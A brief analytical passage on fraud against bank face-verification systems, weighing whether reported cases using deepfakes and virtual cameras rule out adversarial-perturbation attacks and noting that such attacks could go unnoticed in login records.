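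The account of the Hangzhou case mentions deepfakes and a virtual camera, but no adversarial perturbation. The toolkit report likewise describes fake photos and videos. These incidents show fraud methods that work without perturbations, but they don't rule out that some fraudsters have used them. A bank could easily miss a perturbation attack, because a perturbed image that passes looks like any other accepted selfie in the login records.
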